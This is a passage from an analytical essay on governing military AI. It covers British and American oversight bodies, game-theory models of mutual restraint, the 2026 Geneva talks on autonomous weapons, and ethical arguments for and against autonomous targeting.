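The review's main conclusion is that the barriers reinforce one another, so when a ministry removes one, the next holds it back. Suppose a ministry wants to approve 40 AI systems a year. Every system needs legal review, testing and ethics assessment, but the ministry's lawyers can review 30, its testers 20 and its ethics assessors 12, so only 12 get through. If the ministry doubles the number of assessors, they can review 24 systems, but only 20 get through because the testers can't handle more. The ministry has paid for 12 more ethics reviews and gained 8 approvals, and a minister who looked only at that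 result might decide that the money had been badly spent.

Secrecy can make this worse. If an army classifies its software's mistakes, the few outside experts who could help can't study them, and officials who want money for more testers can't cite them publicly. Without those testers, the buying office is more likely to sign a contract that gives it no access to the training data, which leaves the next team of testers with less to examine.

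Updates cause trouble even after a careful approval. According to *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025), an AI system that was ready when an army deployed it can become "un-ready" later. If approval takes 120 days and the developer releases a new version every 40 days, the army will be three versions behind when it gets permission. It can use the approved version, which may have faults the developer has since fixed, or a newer one that nobody has approved. The paper accepts that reviews cause delays but defends them as deliberate friction.

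Old data can be as dangerous as old software. Cole and Wilkinson report allegations that the American strike on a school in Iran relied on out-of-date data. An algorithm reportedly identified the target, and the people overseeing it missed the mistake. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a potential war crime. If these reports are right, the failure closely resembled the one in the targeting example.

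A review of publications can show which barriers researchers write about, but not how often each one stops a real project. Researchers may also miss problems that only people with security clearances can see. Britain's defence ministry funded the work through its science laboratory, although the conclusions are unfavourable to defence ministries. Toffert and colleagues recommend governance arrangements that fit together, dedicated money and expertise, and ethical oversight throughout a system's life. Their argument implies that a ministry would have to do all three at about the same time.

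### Britain's responsible AI officers

Britain has done more than publish principles. Seventeen defence organisations, from the Army and the Royal Navy to the Oil and Pipeline Agency, have now appointed the Responsible AI Senior Officers that JSP 936 calls for. The officers make sure their organisations have suitable procedures and training, and submit a yearly statement backed by evidence that auditors can check.

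The officers don't develop, test or certify AI systems, and they aren't responsible for how units use them in operations. In the targeting example, the officer would have to ensure that the army had a way to deal with risks like an old map, but somebody else would have to notice that the map in use was a month old.

The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises the first round of statements and describes the ministry's use of responsible AI practices as at a "formative stage". More than half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. But every statement mentioned the need for skilled people, and the ministry called the shortage its most significant challenge. In some organisations, technical experts were helping the senior officer on top of their normal jobs. Organisations also wanted more consistent contract terms, and the ministry warned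 that some might lack the experience to be "intelligent customers".

These problems closely match the barriers in the Oxford review, and the ministry had little reason to exaggerate them. Its more favourable conclusion, that the level of governance matched the level of AI activity, deserves less weight because it rests on the organisations' own statements. The ministry gave no figures for how many projects the officers had delayed, changed or stopped. It also left out the wider effects of using AI, so the report can't show whether civilians are any safer.

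The Ministry of Defence gets outside advice from an ethics panel that includes critics of autonomous weapons and people from industry. Its *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) record that the panel met in December 2025 for the eleventh time since 2021 and the first time in ten months. Members asked to meet more often. They wanted the policy to give people practical ways to disagree with a machine, and to consider the ethical risks of *not* using AI. The ministry had still not confirmed who would chair the panel in future. A panel that meets two or three times a year can help write a policy, but it can't monitor software that changes every few weeks.

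Meanwhile, ministers have been pushing for speed. In June 2026 the defence secretary and other leaders wrote to all defence personnel to stress the importance of exploiting AI faster than Britain's adversaries, according to *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026). A senior officer who wants to delay a project now has to do so despite this pressure.

Cole and Wilkinson argued in October that investment was getting ahead of safeguards. Britain plans to spend more than $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030. In August the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, signed an agreement that lets Britain train military AI on battlefield data from Ukraine, and in September he announced an AI partnership with the United States. Cole and Wilkinson called for mandatory testing, more openness about how the ministry carries out its policy, and a larger British role in shaping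 international rules. They also warned that Britain depends heavily on American technology, and that some in Westminster fear a "kill switch".

The Ukrainian agreement shows why the testing matters. Data from a real war is valuable, but a model trained on data from a front line with few civilians may do badly in a crowded city, as the model in the targeting example did. Testers would need to know where the data came from and have the authority to refuse approval.

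### Fewer testers in Washington

In the United States, the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has more independence than Britain's officers. It checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions and reports directly to the defence secretary and to Congress. In a May 2025 memo, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 46 staff, about half its previous size, and to stop using contractors. He said a review had found redundant work and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

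The army, navy and air force want their own projects to succeed, so the office's independent tests are useful even if they duplicate some of the services' own. Outsiders could judge the effect of the cuts by how many systems the smaller office tests and how often it finds serious faults.

The Pentagon also wants to adopt AI faster. A January 2025 executive order encouraged this across the government, according to *AI Governance* by Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy set a goal of deploying the latest models within 30 days of their public release. Testers can run thousands of automated trials in that time, but they probably can't also study how analysts behave after several weeks of relying on the new model and then get the developer to fix any problems.

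Britain has appointed more people to promote responsible AI but has given them little power over particular systems. The United States has an independent office, but with fewer people to do the work. The Senate's draft defence bill would increase testing of autonomous weapons, but Congress would also have to fund the extra testing.

### The argument that restraint is self-defeating

Even a well-staffed ministry may hesitate to act on its principles if it thinks its enemy will ignore the rules. *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, from the European think tank cep, argues that Western requirements for meaningful human control make strategic sense only if other countries make commitments that inspectors can verify. Otherwise, the countries that accept limits put themselves at a disadvantage without getting the wider humanitarian or deterrent benefits.

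To illustrate the argument, consider a simple game in which two rival armies each choose whether to *restrain* their targeting AI, by testing it fully and keeping strict limits, or to *rush* it into use. Each box shows army A's payoff first, then army B's. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | B restrains | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A rushes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

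If army B restrains its AI, army A gets a payoff of 4 by rushing and 3 by restraining. If B rushes, A gets 1 by rushing and 0 by restraining. Rushing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. Both armies therefore rush and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had restrained their AI. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The reasoning is correct for these payoffs, but it depends on the assumptions that restraint makes an army less effective, that neither army can discover what the other is doing in time to respond, that they choose only once, and that accidents don't change the payoffs.

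### When the assumptions change

Rushed software may not give an army an advantage, because it can shoot down friendly aircraft or waste missiles on buildings the enemy has left. Suppose such mistakes lower an army's score by 2 points whenever it rushes. If B shows restraint, A now gets 2 by rushing and 3 by showing restraint. If B rushes, A gets −1 by rushing and 0 by showing restraint. Restraint is better for A in both cases, even without a treaty or trust. In this game, that holds whenever the mistakes lower the score by more than 1 point.

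Many of the safeguards discussed so far are probably of this kind. A rule against using old maps would have saved the families in the house and avoided wasting a missile, since the fighters had gone. Other safeguards put the army at a disadvantage. The stricter threshold, for example, spares civilian buildings but leaves more fighters free to attack the army's soldiers.

Verification can help with these more demanding limits. Suppose A plans to rush in secret, and there is a probability *q* that B will find out in time to rush as well. A gets 1 if B finds out and 4 if it doesn't, so its average payoff is 4 − 3*q*. If *q* is above one-third, that is less than the 3 A would get from mutual restraint. Inspectors could therefore discourage cheating even if they missed most of it.

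Inspectors can't use satellites to check agreed limits on software, as they can to count missile silos. An army could show them a version of its software that obeys the limits and install another after they left. It could let them watch tests, or keep tamper-proof logs for them to read after an attack, but either would reveal some of its methods. Inspectors could also mistake an honest fault for cheating, and a false accusation could end the agreement.

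Reciprocity can support restraint if the armies expect to face the same choice again. Suppose each army restrains its AI until the other rushes, then rushes every year after that. An army that rushes first gains 1 point that year (4 instead of 3) but loses 2 in every later year (1 instead of 3). It does better to keep restraining its AI if the rivalry has more than a one-in-three chance of continuing each year. Reciprocity fails if a single year's advantage would win the war, because the loser would have no chance to respond.

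Fear of accidents leads to mutual restraint only if the armies can also coordinate. Suppose that when both armies rush, their systems may react to each other and start a war that neither wants, and that this risk lowers each side's score by 2 points, to −1. If A is sure that B will rush, A does better by restraining, which scores 0. But if A expects B to be cautious, it still does better by rushing. Each army therefore has a reason to convince the other that it won't back down, like the drivers in a game of chicken.

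None of these payoffs includes the lives of enemy civilians. A government that cares about those lives has a further reason for restraint, whatever the enemy does. Cancelling an attack would save the four families even if the other army had no safeguards. The law of war mostly works this way too, since an enemy's attacks on civilians don't entitle an army to attack civilians in return. cep's argument supports seeking verification more strongly than it supports giving up on restraint.

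Governments also tend to treat the race in military AI as a given, though it is partly a result of their own decisions. Assaad, Dorsey and Renic, the editors of a special issue of the Australian Army Journal, ask whether the race is as inevitable as often described. They also ask what it would permit a government to do even if it were, and who would be harmed by taking more risks. They answer that those harmed are too often innocent people.

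### Geneva, November 2026

If rival governments were in the prisoner's dilemma above, they should want a treaty that reliably restrained both sides, because each would get 3 instead of 1. They had a chance to start negotiating one in November 2026, at a Geneva conference on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention has 128 member states and restricts particular kinds of weapons through separate agreements called protocols.

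In 2023 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) told a group of government experts to "consider and formulate" elements of an agreement on autonomous weapons, without deciding whether it would be binding. The Dutch chair drafted and repeatedly revised a text. By September 2025, 42 countries thought it was good enough to start negotiations on, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

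The push for a treaty grew before the conference, with 50 states, including France, Germany and Brazil, supporting an Irish-led plan for 25 days of negotiations in 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which relays a Guardian report, reports that Britain did not back the plan. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama put a proposal for negotiations to the conference. During the week, campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

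Edwards (2026) reported in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wanted the rules to ban autonomous weapons that target people, as well as systems that people can't adequately understand, predict or control. Neither such a ban nor Anthropic's exclusion of autonomous warfare would have covered the attack on the families' house.

About a dozen states opposed a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, including the United States, Russia and Israel, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. The United States preferred voluntary norms and largely wanted each country to set its own controls in line with international humanitarian law. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, it had argued that autonomous functions could reduce harm to civilians, for example by making weapons more accurate. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that Russia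 considered existing law sufficient. Russia also cited its 2024 paper, in which it said the talks had to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

The law of war already covers autonomous weapons, as Russia argues, but it doesn't specify how well a commander must understand a weapon before using it, or whether the weapon may attack people without a person approving each target. A treaty could settle those questions. The United States prefers voluntary norms, and the case for them is stronger than critics usually admit, because governments can revise them quickly as the technology changes, although governments can also quickly ignore them.

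The conference made decisions by consensus, so any member could block them. Even if each of the 128 members independently had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a text, the chance that all of them would accept it was only about 28 per cent (0.99¹²⁸). In practice, diplomats knew which governments would object and weakened the text to satisfy them. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces the changes.

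| Time | What the draft proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" based mainly on existing law |
| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument", with prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, by 3.30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

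Løvold writes for an organisation that campaigns for a treaty, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports the same outcome. The expert group will work on the text in 2027 and 2028. States will decide later whether it should be binding, and any one of them will be able to block it.

The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward (quoted in Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty. Both reactions are understandable. The new mandate calls for an agreement, while the 2023 mandate called only for elements of one. But after three more years of talks, the members still haven't decided whether the agreement will be legally binding.

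The result also casts some doubt on the idea that the major powers are trapped in a race they all want to leave. Perhaps they want mutual restraint but don't believe anyone could verify it. They may also expect to do better in a race than under a treaty, in which case their payoffs differ from those in the table. Better inspections could reduce the distrust, but they wouldn't persuade a government that expects to win.

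Supporters could negotiate a treaty in another forum where no single opponent could block it, as governments did for landmines and cluster bombs. Such a treaty could set standards for the countries that joined and make the weapons less acceptable. It would not bind the United States or Russia without their consent, so it would do little to change how they compete with each other.

### Who advises the people making the rules

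The experts who draft the new text will need to know what the technology can do, and the companies that sell it have much of that knowledge. *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026), an essay by two researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes how the UN and the REAIM summits have invited companies to contribute. The companies' help could turn into undue influence over the rules, which is known as *regulatory capture*.

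Capture can happen without bribery or even dishonesty. Suppose an army asks the developer of its targeting system how old a map can safely be. The developer's product updates its maps once a month, so its engineers are used to monthly maps and suggest 30 days. The army writes that figure into its standard. Other suppliers then have no reason to offer anything better, and the developer can truthfully say that its product complies. A large company might also support certification that it can afford but a smaller competitor can't, even if the tests do little to protect civilians.

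Governments have insisted that they alone will make the decisions. SIPRI's researchers reply that formal control isn't enough if officials know too little to judge what companies tell them. Britain's shortage of skills matters here too, because an organisation that can't be an intelligent customer will also struggle to tell a real technical limit from a company's commercial preference.

If officials keep companies out of the discussion, they might write rules that nobody can meet or miss dangers that engineers know about. A ministry could ask companies for evidence instead of draft rules, publish as much of it as security allows, and have its own staff check it. For the map limit, the staff could compare old maps with recent drone images and count how many supposedly empty houses had people in them.

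## Would ethical military AI make war less harmful or only more acceptable?

Some engineers and officials think ethical military AI could save so many civilians that refusing to use it would be wrong. Some critics reply that even a well-designed system would wrong the people it killed, or that it would mainly help governments fight more wars with a clearer conscience.

How convincing these arguments are depends on the system. Two useful tests are the targeting software in the earlier example and Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on American warships that fires at incoming missiles automatically because a crew would react too slowly.

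### The humanitarian case

Ronald Arkin, whose team designed the ethical governor, starts from how badly people behave in war. The argument that Arkin makes in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* runs roughly like this:

1. Soldiers have always killed civilians unlawfully, and neither law nor training has stopped them.
2. Many of the causes are human, such as fear, frustration and the wish to avenge dead friends.
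3. Designers can build a robot that has none of these feelings and no need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is sure of a target.
4. Robots may eventually have better sensors than soldiers do, and combine reports from many places faster.
5. If robots would therefore kill fewer civilians than soldiers would, an army may have a moral duty to use them.

*In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* emphasises that Arkin asks only that robots do better than the average soldier. Suppose soldiers would wrongly kill 30 civilians in 1,000 attacks and robots would kill 20. The robots would still do terrible things, but ten more civilians would die if they were withheld. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) makes a similar point about command, arguing that restraint also has a moral downside when it leads to avoidable harm.

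Arkin's most convincing argument is that a robot can accept risk. A guard who waits to find out whether an approaching car contains a bomb risks his life, while an army that uses a robot risks only a machine. But a remote-controlled robot has the same advantage, so this is mainly a reason to move soldiers out of danger. It is a reason to let a machine choose targets only where no radio link would work.

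The lack of emotion is a more doubtful benefit. In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz (2023) point out that systematic killing has been part of some of the darkest episodes in history. Feelings can also restrain people. In *War and Technology*, French describes a US Marine colonel, Michael Campbell, who was ordered to destroy three tanks beside a poor civilian community in Somalia in 1992. The turrets turned towards his unit, and his men urgently asked to fire first. Something made him refuse, and then the hatches opened and children climbed out. The enemy had abandoned the tanks overnight, and the children had been playing in them. Software that recognised tanks perfectly would have labelled all three as military targets. A robot could have risked waiting, but only if its designers had given it a reason to.

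French also objects that Arkin compares real soldiers with robots that don't exist yet, which makes his claim hard to test. Arkin's own prototype had run only in simulation. But he is more cautious than his critics sometimes suggest. Arkin (2015) would restrict armed robots to narrow missions, such as guarding a perimeter, and use them alongside soldiers. He supports a moratorium until research shows whether the robots can save civilians, and would accept a ban if they can't.

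Ash Carter, the US defence secretary from 2015 to 2017, makes a different case for using AI in *The Moral Dimension of AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022). He assumes that armies will use AI and asks what could excuse a terrible mistake. He imagines telling reporters, the morning after an airstrike has killed bystanders, that "the machine did it", and thinks they would be right to reject this. He argues that an occasional tragedy is defensible only if people had carefully checked the algorithm, the data and how they were used. He compares these checks to the rule that two qualified people must be present whenever anyone handles a nuclear weapon, which applied even to him as defence secretary.

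Carter's auditors would ask whether the data was out of date or unrepresentative, and whether the training data matched the place where the army used the system. The army in the targeting example fails both tests, so it has no excuse for the deaths in the house. The weakness of Carter's standard is that it judges the care taken over a system and not the total harm. A careful army that attacks often could cause many tragic deaths and still be able to defend each attack.

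Phalanx does well by both men's standards because it protects a crew who would otherwise die, and civilians are rarely nearby as long as the ship stays away from airliners.

### The dignity argument

Suppose a robot never hit a civilian. Some philosophers would still object to letting it kill soldiers:

1. Every human being, including an enemy soldier, has a worth that anyone deciding to kill them must take into account.
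2. A machine can't do this, because it doesn't understand the value of a life.
3. So a machine that decides to kill someone wrongs that person, even if the target is lawful.

Sharkey (2018) reviews several versions of this argument. Some are about the killer's duty to make a considered decision, and others are about the victim, who loses any chance of appealing to an enemy's humanity. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins suggest in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that these weapons violate a kind of contract between human fighters.

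An obvious reply is that an artillery shell doesn't understand the value of a life either. Robert Sparrow, who argued that nobody could justly be held responsible for a robot's war crimes, takes this reply seriously in *Robots and Respect* (2016). He accepts that a robot may be only the means by which an officer kills. That officer may not know who will die, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates.

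Sparrow bases the argument about respect for the enemy partly on convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes the dead person no pain, but it is a war crime because people agree that it shows contempt. If most people think that sending a robot to kill someone also shows contempt, an army that does so disrespects its enemies.

This makes public opinion relevant. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country, which fits Sparrow's claim. But people can support a use less than the other five without thinking it shows contempt. Opinion may also change as these weapons become familiar, and it would be strange if the people they killed were owed less respect as a result. Sparrow admits that relying on convention makes the case against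 these weapons weaker than critics might like.

The dignity argument can also conflict with saving lives. One writer reported that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred American drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army, which were far more destructive. Sparrow replies that consent means little when both options are threats. That is a good criticism of whoever put those civilians in danger, but if an attack is coming either way, an army hardly seems to respect people by choosing the method that kills more of them. Dignity might justify accepting slightly more deaths, but probably not many more.

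Sharkey concludes that dignity is not enough by itself to justify a ban, because people disagree about what it means. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* instead recommends making dignity the main argument. If campaigners object mainly that machines can't identify civilians, engineers may solve that problem, and the objection also implies that using machines to kill soldiers is acceptable.

The argument doesn't apply to Phalanx when it fires at a missile, which has nobody inside, but it does when Phalanx fires at aircraft, as it also can. In the targeting example, a human commander made the decision, so a ban on machines deciding to kill would not cover it. But she never learned that anyone lived in the house, so she can't have considered what their lives were worth. The army could keep the software and correct this by giving her more time and better information.

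### The legitimation argument

Critics also worry that a system can be more ethical in each use and still do more harm overall:

1. Moral doubts make some officials, engineers and voters reluctant to use military AI.
2. Principles, reviews and safeguards reduce these doubts, whether or not they reduce the harm.
3. Armies will therefore use the systems more, and governments may go to war more readily.
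4. The harm from the extra attacks may be greater than the harm that the safeguards prevent.

Suppose the army in the targeting example used to attack ten buildings a day, and one of them contained only civilians. With the software it attacks forty, and two contain only civilians. The army can truthfully claim to have halved its error rate, from 10 to 5 per cent, although it now hits twice as many civilian buildings. At the lower rate, civilians are safer than before only if the army attacks fewer than twenty buildings a day.

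A defender can reply that more attacks may end the war sooner, but the evidence so far isn't encouraging. *The (im)possibility of responsible military AI governance*, a 2024 post on the ICRC's blog, argued that neither the promised protection of civilians nor the quick end to wars had come about.

There is also some evidence that people use ethical language to promote weapons. Schwarz (2025), in *On the new demise of ethics*, recalls hearing the head of a company that makes AI for offensive targeting say "we're the peace activists". In an interview published by Klym (2021), in *The Paradox of AI Ethics in Warfare*, the Pentagon's first chief data officer, Michael Conlin, said the group behind the department's AI principles was full of people "attempting to create cover for a corrupt agenda". He named nobody, and he still thought the principles would be useful if people practised them.

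Bad motives don't make a safeguard useless, and dropping the safeguards might not stop the weapons. The Geneva Conventions also make war more acceptable by making it less cruel, and few people would abolish them for that reason. It would be better for armies to publish the total number of civilians they harm as well as the error rate, and to let reviewers reject a system. A review board that has approved every system it has seen gives outsiders little reassurance.

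Military AI may make leaders more willing to start wars because fewer of their own soldiers would die, but Sparrow points out that remotely piloted drones and other long-distance weapons raise the same worry. Similarly, a captain may sail closer to an enemy coast with Phalanx aboard, but thicker armour could have the same effect, and hardly anyone would ban armour for that reason.

### The skill argument

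Aristotle thought that people learn to judge well by practice, much as they learn a craft. Ringquist and Thompson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, apply this to officers. Both teach at the US Army's staff school, and they don't oppose military AI. Their argument has four steps:

1. Rules can't settle every hard case, so commanders need *practical wisdom*, the ability to notice what matters morally in a particular situation and act on it.
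2. People acquire and keep this ability only by using it.
3. Officers who routinely accept a machine's recommendations stop using it, even if the recommendations are good.
4. They will then lack it when the machine fails or they have to work without it.

*Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence Without Moral Restraints* (2026) links this loss of skill to the wider danger that killing becomes a routine in which nobody sees the victims as people.

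A commander needs moral judgement to decide whether to trust a machine at all, so losing it is riskier than losing a skill machines can replace, such as navigating by the stars. Few sailors can still do that, and ships are safer than they used to be. French cites a study in which senior medical professionals tended to trust their own judgement over an AI system's, while less experienced doctors deferred to it. If soldiers behave similarly, the officers most willing to question the software may be those who learned their job before it was introduced. The study is only indirect evidence, since people who overrule a machine can also be wrong.

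Ringquist and Thompson describe how quickly Israeli and American forces have used AI to choose targets, but they don't try to show that any officer's judgement got worse. They recommend training staff both with and without AI and warning them against relying on it too much. An army could also have analysts write down their own view of a building before they see its AI score.

This objection applies most strongly to software that advises people, including the targeting system, because such software does part of the thinking that used to give analysts practice. The objection is weaker for Phalanx, because people learned little moral judgement when they had only three seconds to shoot at a missile. The captain still has to judge when it is safe to leave the gun on automatic.

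### What evidence would help?

No experiment can show whether a machine insults the people it kills, but the other arguments make claims that researchers could test.

| Claim | Possible test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Robots kill fewer civilians than soldiers do | Give both the same simulated missions, then have outsiders compare real attacks in similar places | The robots do no better in real attacks |
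| More accurate software leads to more harm | Count all civilian deaths before and after an army adopts it, allowing for changes in the fighting | Total deaths fall |
| Ethical safeguards make people accept a weapon | Describe a weapon to two random groups, mentioning safeguards to only one, with the same error rate | Both groups support it equally |
| Officers who use AI lose judgement | Test officers without AI before and after a year of using it, and compare them with officers who never had it | Both groups do equally well |

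French would add that researchers should record what kinds of mistakes a machine makes, as well as how many. A triage system that makes fewer errors than medics would still be unacceptable if it consistently underestimated one race's chances of survival.

The survey by Jungherr and colleagues gives some indirect evidence on the third claim. People who thought AI in general was beneficial were much more likely to support military AI, so advertising its benefits might increase support. But the researchers didn't test this, and people's views on AI and on the military may have a common cause. Unexpectedly, people who saw more risk in AI were also more supportive, perhaps because they thought it would be too dangerous for their country to fall behind.

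### Better design or a ban?

In *Taming the Killer Robot*, Galliott, Cappuccio and Wyatt argue that a ban on autonomous weapons would backfire. It would delay systems that could spare civilians and block the research needed to make them trustworthy. The software is often so close to civilian software that governments could cheat, and there is no agreed definition precise enough to enforce. Militias would ignore the ban. *Taming the Killer Robot* treats the worry about lost skill as reasonable, but suggests that regulation could deal with it.

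Cheating is a real problem, as it is for any limit on software. They are less convincing when they write that the armed forces of democracies thoroughly test new technology before adopting it. The United States kept a nuclear missile on alert for years after its own engineers warned that it was unsafe, and it has recently halved the staff of the office that tests its weapons.

A narrower ban would avoid some of these difficulties. *War criminality* (2022), by Article 36, a British group that campaigns for limits on weapons, proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people directly or cannot be used with meaningful human control. Phalanx could still shoot down missiles, and other weapons could still attack military vehicles. But the ban would be just as hard to verify, and it would not have protected the children in the Somali tanks.

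Arkin and the supporters of a ban can agree to keep these weapons out of use until there is good evidence that they save civilians. If that evidence emerged, Arkin would want armies to use them, while Sparrow would still want a ban because he objects to sending a machine to kill people, however few civilians it hits.
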